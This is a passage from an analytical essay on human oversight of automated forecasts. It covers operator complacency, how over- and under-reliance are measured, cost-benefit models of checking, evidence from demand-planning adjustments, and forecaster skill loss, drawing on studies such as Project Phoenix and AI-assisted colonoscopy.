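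Even an operator who checks as often as they should can miss many faults. Suppose a fault starts at a random moment and stays visible for *d* seconds, and the operator looks every *T* seconds, where *T* is longer than *d*. The chance of catching the fault is *d*/*T*. If faults are visible for 10 seconds and the operator's other work allows a look every 30 seconds, the operator will catch a third of them, which is roughly the rate for the steady software in the 1993 experiment. To show complacency, researchers need to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that the operator looked less often.

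Moray and Inagaki (2000) wrote that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be the fault of a badly designed system. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes the passage.

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard for a flight simulation with one automated task. They assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and looked for the one with the lowest penalty. When they applied their model to earlier data, people with steady, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. This is good evidence against growing complacency as an explanation of the poor detection, though the finding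 of poor detection still stands.

Their conclusion depends on the costs in the model. The best checking schedule there was the same however reliable the automation was. This is hard to accept as a general rule, because a system that fails more often would normally need more checks.

Manzey and colleagues largely met Moray's demand by listing the necessary readings beforehand. Their students checked nearly all the readings on that list. They fell short by a few percentage points, far less than the word "complacency" suggests.

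### A label for accident reports

The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel (2004) doubt that the term "complacency" explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, they use it as their main example of a "folk model", an everyday notion that researchers have adopted without making it measurable. They argue that it replaces one label with another, that no observation could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover.

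Accident reports provide plenty of support for this complaint. If an operator misses a warning, an investigator can write that the operator was complacent, even though the missed warning may be the only evidence of it. Aerossurance describes a review by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, present in 75% of cases. The article raises the possibility that "complacency" was a convenient label.

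After a near miss with a train near Doncaster in 2015, the team involved agreed that they had been complacent. That morning they had walked back along the track without arranging to stop the trains, and nothing had happened, so after lunch they did the same. The earlier success explains their behaviour better than the word "complacent" does. The case also has little to do with checking automation, so it shows how broadly people use the term.

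Hollnagel and Dekker argue that complex systems function because people adapt to situations that designers didn't foresee. They discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software forced the nose down. Nobody had told the pilots that the software existed, so no amount of vigilance could have led them to check it.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered the folk-model charge by defending the concepts of situation awareness (knowing what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can define and measure all three, and that a large body of experiments supports them. They did not include complacency, so their argument applies to it only if researchers can measure it in the same way, separately from the failure it is supposed to explain.

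Claims about complacency can be tested in the laboratory. Manzey's group recorded what information students opened before anyone knew whether they would make a mistake. Some of the group's predictions failed. For example, the researchers expected a higher degree of automation to produce more commission errors, but it did not. Dekker and Hollnagel are right that many accident reports invoke complacency in a way that cannot be refuted, but they are wrong if they mean that nobody could test the idea at all. They suggest measuring what people do instead of guessing at their state of mind, which is close to what Manzey's group did.

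The evidence therefore supports the second premise in a narrower form. People with other work to do notice fewer failures of a steady system, and people who have never seen a system fail check it somewhat less thoroughly. Some also look at contrary data without registering it. These experiments provide no good evidence that checking keeps declining the longer a system works without failing, and none of them took place in a working control room.

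### One check a shift

In a hypothetical control room, grid dispatchers work 12-hour shifts and check the demand forecast only on arrival. A backup plant can make up for a bad forecast if someone notices the error within three hours. If errors start at random times, the chance of catching one in time is 3/12, or 25%. Checking every three hours would catch them all in time, assuming the dispatchers recognise an error when they see it.

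Moray's objection applies here, so a dispatcher who misses three errors out of four is not necessarily complacent. Whether one check is too few depends on how often the forecast goes badly wrong, how serious the consequences of a missed error would be, and what the dispatcher would have to neglect to check again. One check may be plenty in a mild week in May, but the same routine could be complacent when a cold front is arriving and the weather forecast keeps changing.

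Suppose the grid runs short of power one evening and investigators find that the dispatcher logged only one check. Dekker and Hollnagel would warn them against inferring complacency from the shortage. It would be fairer to ask whether the control room had decided beforehand how many checks such a day required, and whether the dispatcher made fewer. If the rules required only one check and the dispatcher made it, the fault was that the rules required too few.

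Even four logged checks would not prove that the dispatcher was paying attention. If a faulty sensor had put 15°C into the forecast on a freezing day, the dispatcher could have opened the temperature page every three hours without noticing the error, and the log would look the same as if the dispatcher had read the page carefully. Manzey's group tested whether people had taken in a reading by stopping them immediately after a decision and asking what the reading had been. A control room could occasionally do the same.

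## How much reliance is right, and when people override too much

Managers who set how many checks control-room operators must make have to consider that each check could catch a bad forecast or lead an operator to replace a good forecast with a worse one. Kahn and colleagues give a military example from 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

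Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs that are better than your own judgement and rejecting those that are worse. Under-reliance means rejecting or altering outputs you should have accepted unchanged. Frequent under-reliance would be evidence against the first premise.

### Measuring reliance

It is hard to judge reliance from an acceptance rate alone. The German dispatchers who followed 70% of their assistant's recommendations may have relied on it too much or too little, depending on which 30% they refused.

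Experimenters usually record a person's answer before and after showing the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results into four outcomes. If the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, switching is correct and keeping the first answer is under-reliance. If the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, keeping the first answer is correct and switching is over-reliance. The two summary measures are the share of right advice that people accepted and the share of wrong advice that they rejected. Someone who follows all advice scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

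Both figures must exclude cases in which the person and the advice agreed from the start, because there was nothing to accept or reject. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates them this way. The experiment with the West Point cadets apparently did not, and its result is misleading. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier rounds and followed wrong advice in only 3.9%, and they conclude that under-reliance was far more common. But the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds, so the 44.4% amounts to nearly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. Even a cadet who was guessing would have agreed with correct advice half the time. The 44.4% must therefore include many rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer.

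Forecasts of demand or river height are rarely exactly right, so reliance on them needs a different measure. *Weight on advice* is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance between the person's first estimate and the advice. If an operator expects demand of 60,000 megawatts, sees a forecast of 64,000 and settles on 61,000, the weight is 1,000/4,000, or 25%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that this is the only usual measure that works for numerical estimates. But it only measures how far people moved, so a weight of 25% could be too high or too low. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts moving to the advice as correct reliance if the advice was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate, even if it was not exactly right.

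Even the two shares can lead to the wrong remedy. Suppose an operator and a forecast disagree on 100 days about whether a power line will overload, and the forecast is right on 70 of them. The operator cannot tell the good forecasts from the bad ones and follows 80% of each, or 56 right forecasts and 24 wrong ones, and so is right on 62 days. Following the forecast every time would have made the operator right on 70 days, so the operator should follow it more, even though 24 of the 38 mistakes came from accepting wrong forecasts and look like over-reliance.

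Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published experiments: people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone, which suggests they relied on it too little, yet the researchers traced most of the loss to people accepting wrong advice. Guo and colleagues propose looking only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and comparing how often the person follows the advice with how often an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. Following it less often than the ideal decision-maker is under-reliance, and more often is over-reliance.

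They then divide the person's losses into two parts. *Reliance loss* comes from following the advice too often or too rarely overall. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it on the wrong occasions, which can happen even if the overall rate is right. To measure either in a control room, someone would have to record the operator's own estimate before the automated forecast appeared.

### When a check pays

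An independent check is worth making if it prevents enough loss on average. If catching a failure prevents the whole loss, each check prevents an average loss of *e·d·L*, where *e* is the forecast's failure rate, *d* is the chance that a check catches a failure, and *L* is the loss from a failure that nobody catches.

A check also has two costs. The first is *c*, for the operator's time and attention. The second arises when the forecast is good, which happens with probability 1 − *e*, and the operator wrongly overrides it. If *f* is the chance of a false override and *K* is the loss it causes, the average cost is (1 − *e*)·*f·K*. Checking therefore pays if

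*e·d·L* > *c* + (1 − *e*)·*f·K*

In a hypothetical example, a check catches half of all failures and leads the operator to override 3% of good forecasts. An uncaught failure costs $500,000, a false override costs $100,000, and the check costs $500.

| Failure rate | Average loss prevented per check | Average cost per check | Does checking pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $2,500 | $3,470 | No |
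| 2% | $5,000 | $3,440 | Yes |
| 20%, in a storm | $50,000 | $2,900 | Yes, by a wide margin |

The break-even failure rate is about 1.4%. False overrides account for most of the cost, $2,940 of the $3,440 in the middle row. If operators cut false overrides from 3% of good forecasts to 1%, checking would pay even at a failure rate of 1%.

The formula also gives a standard for complacency. Skipping the check is the right choice at a failure rate of 1%, but an operator who skips it in the storm is complacent.

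The average failure rate can hide this difference. Suppose the forecast fails on 20% of stormy days and 0.4% of ordinary ones, and 3% of days are stormy. The overall failure rate is about 1%, so an operator who relies on that rate will never check. An operator who checks only on stormy days will gain an average of $47,100 per stormy day.

These figures assume that the operator checks as well in a storm as on a calm day. If stress cut the detection rate to 20% and raised false overrides to 30% of good forecasts, each check would on average prevent $20,000 of losses and cost $24,500. A high failure rate in severe weather therefore justifies more intervention only if operators can still tell bad forecasts from good ones during the storm.

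Operators may also misjudge the failure rate. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which someone learns how good a machine is while deciding when to overrule it. This can lead to "verification bias", because those decisions affect which outputs the person can verify. For example, a train dispatcher who refuses a proposed order never finds out how it would have worked. A grid dispatcher, however, can compare the forecast with the day's actual demand even after overruling it.

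### Acting on a small chance

An operator can also act against a forecast without believing it is wrong. Under the cost–loss rule, protective action that costs *A* and prevents damage of *D* is worth taking when the probability of the damage, *p*, is greater than *A*/*D*.

Suppose it costs $20,000 to close a riverside road for the night, and a flood would do $400,000 of damage if the road were open. Closing the road is worthwhile if the chance of a flood is above 20,000/400,000, or 5%. If a well-calibrated forecast gives a 10% chance, the official should close the road even though a flood is unlikely. Over 100 such nights, closing the road every time would cost $2 million, while leaving it open would lead to about ten floods and $4 million of damage.

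An auditor who read the forecast as "no flood" would count 90 of those 100 closures as mistaken overrides, even though closing the road was the cheaper policy. Before researchers count a departure from a forecast as under-reliance, they need to know whether the operator rejected the forecast or accepted it and acted cautiously.

The operator should be cautious when making the decision and leave the forecast unchanged. If the official raised the 10% to 40% to get the road closed, the next person who used that number for a decision with a different threshold would make the wrong decision.

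### Distrust after a mistake

The best-known evidence that people rely too little on forecasts comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which uses the term for choosing a worse human forecaster over a better algorithm. In the first of its five experiments, 361 people used information from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts for 15 students along with the true results, some made their own 15 forecasts and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

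The model's forecasts were more accurate than people's in every experiment. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when forecasting students' performance, and 90% to 97% larger in two experiments on ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both the model's forecasts and a person's were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

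People seemed to forgive human mistakes more easily than the model's. In all four experiments that tested this, seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it. Seeing a person's errors lowered confidence in the person in only one of the four, even though those errors were larger. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

The students using the space-capsule simulator benefited from an early failure because they checked more carefully afterwards. Dietvorst's participants could not check anything. They had to choose one forecaster for all the remaining rounds, and choosing themselves was unlikely to help because they had no information that the model lacked. Distrust after a failure seems to be useful when people can respond by checking, but harmful when they can only switch the system off.

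Other researchers often cite this work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that people in Dietvorst's control groups, who had seen no results, chose the model more often than the human. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and could then revise their guess. They moved 45% of the way towards the estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people. Logg and colleagues found the same preference in forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction. Other researchers they asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

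Participants preferred the algorithm to other people, but the 45% weight they gave its advice was probably still too low. Advice from one randomly chosen person should generally get a weight of about 50%, and the estimate they received was the average of 415 people's guesses.

Participants' preference for algorithmic advice also weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who made forecasts regularly gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Control-room operators are also professionals and may have their own view, so they may behave more like this group than like the students in the flight simulations.

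### Adjustments to sales forecasts

Sales forecasts provide real records, which the laboratory experiments could not. Companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and demand planners then adjust some of the forecasts to allow for promotions, weather or other news.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Adjustments improved average accuracy at three of the companies. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

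*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) is an earlier working paper with more detail on the four companies. Three were manufacturers, whose planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of monthly forecasts. The fourth was a retailer, whose planners adjusted 14% of weekly forecasts in one product group and 8% in another. The table shows the average percentage error, excluding extreme values, and how often planners moved a forecast away from what customers later bought.

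| Adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Moved the wrong way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 20.5% |

When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, they chose the right direction about as often as chance would. The manufacturers' upward adjustments were less bad than the average suggests. The median error fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very poor adjustments must have raised the average error.

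Fildes and colleagues think optimism is the main cause of the errors. Poor timing could explain some of them, if planners expected a rise in sales a month too early, but when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast just after moving one the wrong way, they were wrong again 43.3% of the time. Fildes and colleagues also cite experiments in which people saw patterns in random variation and adjusted forecasts without any extra information. In one, by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting even though a display showed that the adjustments were making their forecasts less accurate and costing them money.

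Some planners may have raised forecasts on purpose, because running out of stock can cost more than having too much. The cost–loss rule would justify ordering extra stock in that case, but the ordering software is designed for unbiased forecasts. The planners also told the researchers they were aiming for accuracy.

The automated forecasts were not excellent even before people adjusted them. For the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate than either the software or the planners. Adjusting a forecast that poor is reasonable in principle, and the planners' downward adjustments did improve it.

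More recent evidence is only slightly more favorable to planners' adjustments. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. *Forecast value added* is the error before an adjustment minus the error after it. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. Large downward adjustments again did well, while upward ones did badly. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. Planners seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead.

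This seems to conflict with the usual reason for keeping people involved. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a recent study of product demand in which AI did well where data were frequent, but human judgement remained essential in rare or unexpected situations. Both findings could be true, because planners may know something useful about a few unusual weeks and still lose part of the benefit by making small changes to the forecasts for ordinary ones. Large adjustments did better than small ones, which fits this explanation.

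People tend to override forecasts in difficult cases, so it is important to compare the same forecast before and after an adjustment. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a drug-sales forecasting system, warns that a link between overrides and errors does not show that the reviewer caused the errors. If a control room found larger errors on days when operators overrode the forecast, the weather might have caused both the errors and the overrides.

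Developers have started to have AI adjust forecasts. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), a language model makes the adjustments, within set limits and with evidence for each. *JudgeCast* (2026), a system that adjusts its own forecasts, still made similar mistakes on data from PJM, an American electricity market. It moved some forecasts in the wrong direction and others away from values that were already close.

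Similar past periods generally supported the adjustments that proved needless, and nothing known at the time showed that they were unnecessary. Some of the planners' harmful adjustments were probably also reasonable when they were made. But bad luck should affect upward and downward adjustments about equally, so it does not explain why the upward ones did so much worse.

### People and AI in combination

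Human oversight assumes that a person and a system together will do better than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

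When the AI was better than the person, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone, but when the person was better, they did 0.46 standard deviations better than either alone. Researchers found both patterns using the same type of advice and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to leave the task to the AI. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI.

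Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. In Guo and colleagues' terms, such people have less discrimination loss. This gives some reason to worry about very accurate forecasts, because operators whose own predictions are much less accurate will probably be poor judges of when the forecast is wrong.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine experiments on generative AI, covering 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, though the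 researchers treat this as a hypothesis to test. They excluded simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, so the results provide little direct evidence about demand or flood forecasts.

Neither analysis proves that people overrode too much. People working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone because they rejected good advice, or because they chose the wrong times to reject advice. Average performance is also not the best test of oversight in infrastructure. By the checking formula, operators who make forecasts slightly less accurate on most days can still be worth having if they catch a few failures that would have done far more harm than the lost accuracy.

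### How one person makes both errors

The habit of blending an algorithm's recommendation with one's own judgement can produce both over-reliance and under-reliance, even in people who are neither trusting nor suspicious by nature. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people did this. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when that insight was less valuable.

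A grid operator who always settles halfway between the software's forecast and a personal estimate can rely on the forecast too little one day and too much the next. On an ordinary day, the forecast might be 50,200 megawatts, the operator's estimate 51,000 and actual demand 50,000. The operator settles on 50,600, which is 600 too high, when the forecast was only 200 too high. The next day, a large factory closes, which the operator knows about but the software has no data on. The forecast is 50,000, the operator's estimate is 48,200 and actual demand is 48,000. The operator settles on 49,100, which is 1,100 too high, when the personal estimate was only 200 too high.

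The manufacturers' planners also seem to have made both errors. They adjusted most forecasts, often for the worse, but left alone some that needed changing. The software forecasts they left alone had a median error of 13.6%, compared with 22.2% for repeating the previous month's sales, so the software was usually more accurate. But the average error of those forecasts was 60.5%, compared with 37.5% for repeating the previous month's sales, so the software must have made a few very large errors that the planners did not correct. Fildes and colleagues suggest that the planners sometimes failed to act when the latest sales figures showed that a forecast needed adjusting.

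*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites similar evidence from Sele and Chugunova, who found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. If grid and flood forecasters behave this way, overriding frequently would not protect them, because they would mostly change forecasts that didn't need changing.

Circumstances also affect which error is more likely. The flight-simulation students, who were busy and often had no answer of their own, accepted too much. Demand planners discuss forecasts in meetings where someone usually has an opinion, and they change too much. A grid dispatcher could make both errors in one shift, by marking down a demand forecast that was wrong last week and then approving a long list of recommended plants without looking closely. Time pressure probably makes people more likely to accept recommendations.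 *Discretion in the Loop* also cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied on algorithms when they had to decide quickly.

The first premise therefore needs narrowing. The sales records count against it, since planners changed many forecasts they should have left alone. These records come from companies, where a mistake means too much stock or too little, so they do not show that grid or flood operators do the same. But they rule out a general human tendency to accept forecasts too readily. The evidence supports the narrower view that people often misjudge which forecasts to accept, and that they accept too many when they are busy, have no estimate of their own and have not seen the system fail.

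That still supports the wider argument if severe failures tend to occur in those conditions. But it changes the remedy, because simply telling operators to be more suspicious could backfire. Suppose the warning raised the detection rate in the checking example from 50% to 60% but also doubled false overrides, from 3% of good forecasts to 6%. At a failure rate of 2%, each check would prevent $6,000 of losses and cost $6,380, so checking would go from saving money to losing it.

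## Loss of forecasting skill and training against it

Advising operators to be more suspicious of forecasts helps only if they can distinguish a bad forecast from a good one. The third premise is that years of relying on forecasts erode this skill. This is hard to test because researchers would need to compare how well operators could work without the forecast before they came to rely on it and how well they can now, and control rooms rarely switch off a working forecast to measure this.

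### Bainbridge and Snellman

Bainbridge's classic 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, argues that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when the automatic system fails. People lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has mostly watched for several years will be clumsy at the controls and slow to recall how the process behaves. Someone controlling a plant by hand also knows its current state from the previous hours of work, while an operator who has been watching has to work it out during the emergency. Operators usually take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill at that moment than ordinary control requires.

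Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She also suspected that the first operators of an automated plant do well only because they learned the job by hand, in which case the lack of skill would appear when they retire.

Operators can get little practice at handling forecast failures. In the checking example, 3% of days are stormy and the forecast fails on a fifth of those, so an operator who works 180 shifts a year would meet about one such failure annually. Roughly one trainee in three would finish the first year without seeing one.

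Skill loss can also cause further skill loss. In that example, a check that caught half of all failures was worth making when the forecast failed 2% of the time. Suppose the operator's skill declines and the check catches only a quarter. Each check then prevents $2,500 of losses and costs $3,440, so the operator is right to stop checking on ordinary days, but loses the practice those checks provided. In a storm, a check that catches a quarter of failures still prevents $25,000 of losses at a cost of $2,900, so it is well worth making, but the operator now has even less practice at it.

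Weather forecasters had a similar worry before Bainbridge wrote. In 1977 Leonard Snellman, head of scientific services for the US National Weather Service's western region, complained that forecasters were passing on model output as their own forecast, which he called "meteorological cancer". They could arrive at work, put the computer's numbers into words and go home without using any meteorology, and he thought more and more of them did.

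Snellman described forecasters who had a skill but didn't use it, while Bainbridge asked what happens to a skill that goes unused. Forecasters who still have the skill can recover by deciding to look at the weather map, but those who have lost it wouldn't know how to interpret the map.

*The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process*, by Stuart, Market and colleagues, reports on a 2004 forum of up to 200 meteorologists. One proposal was that forecasters should work like airline pilots, stepping in only at critical times and returning to traditional forecasting if the computers failed, especially in severe weather. Bainbridge argues that people who have given up a job cannot simply resume it in a crisis, which would make this arrangement risky. Participants also wanted training in diagnosing the weather to continue throughout a forecaster's career, separately from software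 training.

In *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022) expect that as models improve, American forecasters will make their own changes only for high-impact events. They also ask whether editing an automated forecast is really forecasting. If forecasters intervene only in dangerous weather, they will also have to practise intervening then.

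### Forecasting without the models

In 1982, the Pacific Weather Centre in Vancouver tested forecasting without numerical models. *Experiment in forecasting without numerical models* (Baerg, Neil and Lauze, 1983) records a concern that the growing amount of model guidance, some of it of doubtful quality, was harming forecasters. The centre therefore ran an experimental office without models alongside its regular one for two working weeks, from 29 November to 3 December and from 6 to 10 December (Haering, 1983). It scored surface pressure charts, cloud, precipitation and temperature, and planned five technical notes on the results.

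The experiment covered ten days in one early winter, which is a small sample. It also took place in 1982, when many working forecasters had presumably learned their trade with much worse models. By Bainbridge's reasoning, they would have lost the least skill, so even an excellent performance from them would be weak evidence about the skill of later forecasters.

*Project Phoenix* (McCarthy, Purcell and Ball, 2007) describes a repeat of the idea in early 2001, after almost two more decades of model development. For two weeks, three forecasters at the Prairie Storm Prediction Centre in Winnipeg wrote the noon and late-afternoon public forecasts for Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba. They started from the text produced by SCRIBE, Canada's automated forecasting software, and could change it using only radar, satellite images, surface reports and weather-balloon soundings. They saw no other model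 output. The organisers then scored SCRIBE's forecasts, the Phoenix team's and the official ones that the centre had issued as usual.

The Phoenix team improved on SCRIBE by more than the organisers had expected, and also did significantly better than the official forecasts. MET-MAR's *Prévision au Canada. Les méthodes traditionnelles supérieures aux modèles* (2002), a French summary of a report in the Winnipeg Free Press, gives the early score as 4.1 for Phoenix and 6.5 for the regular forecasters. The score counts errors in temperature, precipitation, wind and other elements, so lower is better, and Phoenix's was 37% lower. (The French article mentions two forecasters instead of three.)

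Purcell and Carlsen, two meteorologists at the Winnipeg centre, explain that the scoring system built for Phoenix weighted each kind of error by how much the public minded it, according to a 2002 survey. The score therefore doesn't convert into degrees or millimetres of rain, so it is hard to say what a gap of 2.4 points meant to anyone planning a day outdoors.

The centre repeated the experiment a few months later and got the same result, then made it a training programme for all its meteorologists. More than a dozen further groups did a one-week version, including one made up only of senior staff and another only of recent graduates. McCarthy and colleagues report that every group improved greatly on the automated forecast and at least slightly on the official one. Canada's national weather service then adopted the programme to prepare forecasters for high-impact weather.

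This is very unlikely to be luck. If each group had only an even chance of beating the official forecast, a run of 12 wins would happen about once in 4,096 tries.

### Was it lost skill?

The Phoenix result is odd because the official forecasters were less accurate than colleagues who had less information. The official forecasters had the radar, the soundings and the models. A forecaster who gave every source its proper weight would not, on average, do worse for having more of them, so something about the way the official forecasters worked was making their forecasts less accurate.

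Loss of skill was one of the suspected problems from the start. Jay Anderson, a meteorologist at Environment Canada, said at the time that he and his colleagues had wanted to return to the conditions of 1972 to see whether they could still use pencil and paper, and whether they had lost their competence by blindly trusting the computer. The Phoenix forecasters seem to have kept their ability, since they were forecasting well within two weeks of putting the models away.

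The later groups strengthen this point, because the organisers might have picked unusually good forecasters for the first trial but eventually put the whole staff through the course. Even the recent graduates beat the official forecasts, though they had trained when models were already good and had never worked without them for long. Either a week was enough to teach them the skill, or they already had it and needed a push to use it.

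The Phoenix teams could still have lost some skill. Nobody scored forecasters on the same system in 1972, so the teams could have been worse than their predecessors and still better than the official desk. But the trial is evidence against the strong version of the third premise, that the skill is gone by the time anyone needs it.

Misplaced attention is a better explanation. A forecaster who spends the morning comparing model charts has less time for the radar, and taking the charts away gives that time back. Patrick McCarthy, who co-founded Phoenix, said in 2002 that the models had become very good and that many more people now gave the computer's number more weight than a measured observation, which is very close to the definition of automation bias. In *Minding the Weather*, a review of a book on how expert forecasters think, he attributes the result to forecasters' growing dependence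 on models, which he says has harmed their performance. His view needs some discounting because he is judging his own project, but the scores are consistent with it.

Being in a trial also affects how people perform. According to MET-MAR, the Phoenix forecasters worked in offices separate from their colleagues. They knew they would be scored, which makes people try harder, and they may also have had fewer interruptions. Repeating the exercise with a dozen new groups doesn't remove this problem, because it was new and competitive for each group.

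The scoring itself may have helped. Purcell and Carlsen attribute the considerable improvement in the official forecasts after 2001 to the revival of short-term forecasting techniques and to what forecasters learned from detailed scores. By the fourth run, the Phoenix teams were still winning, but by less. The official forecasters may have picked up the Phoenix methods or started to care about being scored, or the first result may have been unusually good.

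Phoenix had no second team in the same downtown office that was scored the same way but had the models available, so it could not separate these explanations. Attention probably accounts for most of the gap and novelty for some of it, but the size of each share is a guess.

The comparison is also 25 years old. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) now runs a hybrid system that combines an AI model with traditional physical modelling, so a Phoenix team today would be compared with a much better system. Observations from the past hour may still be a better guide than any model to the next few hours, which is roughly the lead time at which flash-flood warnings are decided.

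### Three to five days ahead

Phoenix tested short-range forecasts, for which radar is of some use to forecasters, but radar is of very little use for predicting the weather four days ahead. The Winnipeg centre handed its extended forecasts, for days three to five, entirely to SCRIBE in 2001, mainly because of workload. Its meteorologists complained a great deal and were sure they could do better. The centre offered to score any changes they suggested, but for more than three years nobody formally accepted.

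From 30 September to 15 December 2004, Carlsen revised SCRIBE's extended forecasts for five prairie cities. He compared about six models and several outside forecasts, and used his judgement about weather patterns. He had the centre's best scores that year and the second-best the year before. The season also gave him an advantage, because SCRIBE and the models perform worst on the prairies in autumn.

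His other opponent was VIPER, a deliberately crude program that contained no meteorology. It changed every "sunny" forecast to a mix of sun and cloud. If the forecast high was less than nine degrees above the low, it raised the high until the gap was nine.

| Element | Carlsen's changes | Share that helped | Change in SCRIBE's error, Carlsen | Change in SCRIBE's error, VIPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
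| Cloud cover | 310 | 82% | −57% | −54% |
| Temperature | 102 | 71% | −6% | −18% |
| Precipitation | 75 | 36% | +7% | +1% |
| Wind | 8 | 38% | Slightly worse | No changes made |
| All | 495 | 72% | −4% | −9% |

Carlsen, the best forecaster in the building, reduced the error by 4%, while VIPER reduced it by 9%. He noted that his process would be easy to automate. Most of his improvement came from cloud cover, which the public cared about least, and he worsened the forecasts of precipitation, which the public cared about most. One forecaster in one season is a small sample, but Purcell had helped run Phoenix and had no obvious reason to want this result.

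Lack of practice after three years of automation is unlikely to explain Carlsen's poor results, because forecasters had little skill to lose. In the five years to January 2001, when the centre's meteorologists still routinely revised these forecasts, they cut the average error in day-three maximum temperatures by 0.15 degrees, to 4.01 degrees, which is also about 4%. Their revisions made the forecasts of overnight lows worse.

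This narrows the third premise, because losing a skill matters only where the skill improved the forecast. For the Canadian forecasters, that was mainly in the first day or two. Rare events are less reassuring. Purcell and Carlsen found that meteorological knowledge mattered most for precipitation and for spells of unusual heat or cold, but forecasts of these uncommon events had an unacceptably high error rate whether a person or a program made them.

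American records suggest that forecasters have kept useful short-range skill. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2013) found that, over two decades, human forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center improved on two major models by 20% to 40% when forecasting an inch or more of precipitation for the following day. But those forecasters could consult the models, so the figures don't measure how well they would forecast without them.

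### Measured losses with AI

The clearest recent measurement comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients in the months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the months after, when they were using AI for some of their other patients.

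A fall of six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, is large for a few months. The study also makes the comparison that the third premise calls for, between unaided performance before and after doctors began using AI. But the patients differed between the two periods, and the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else could have caused the fall. The result is also ambiguous in the same way as Phoenix. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each suspicious spot may scan the screen less actively when there is no box, and they might break that habit of attention faster than they could relearn a lost skill.

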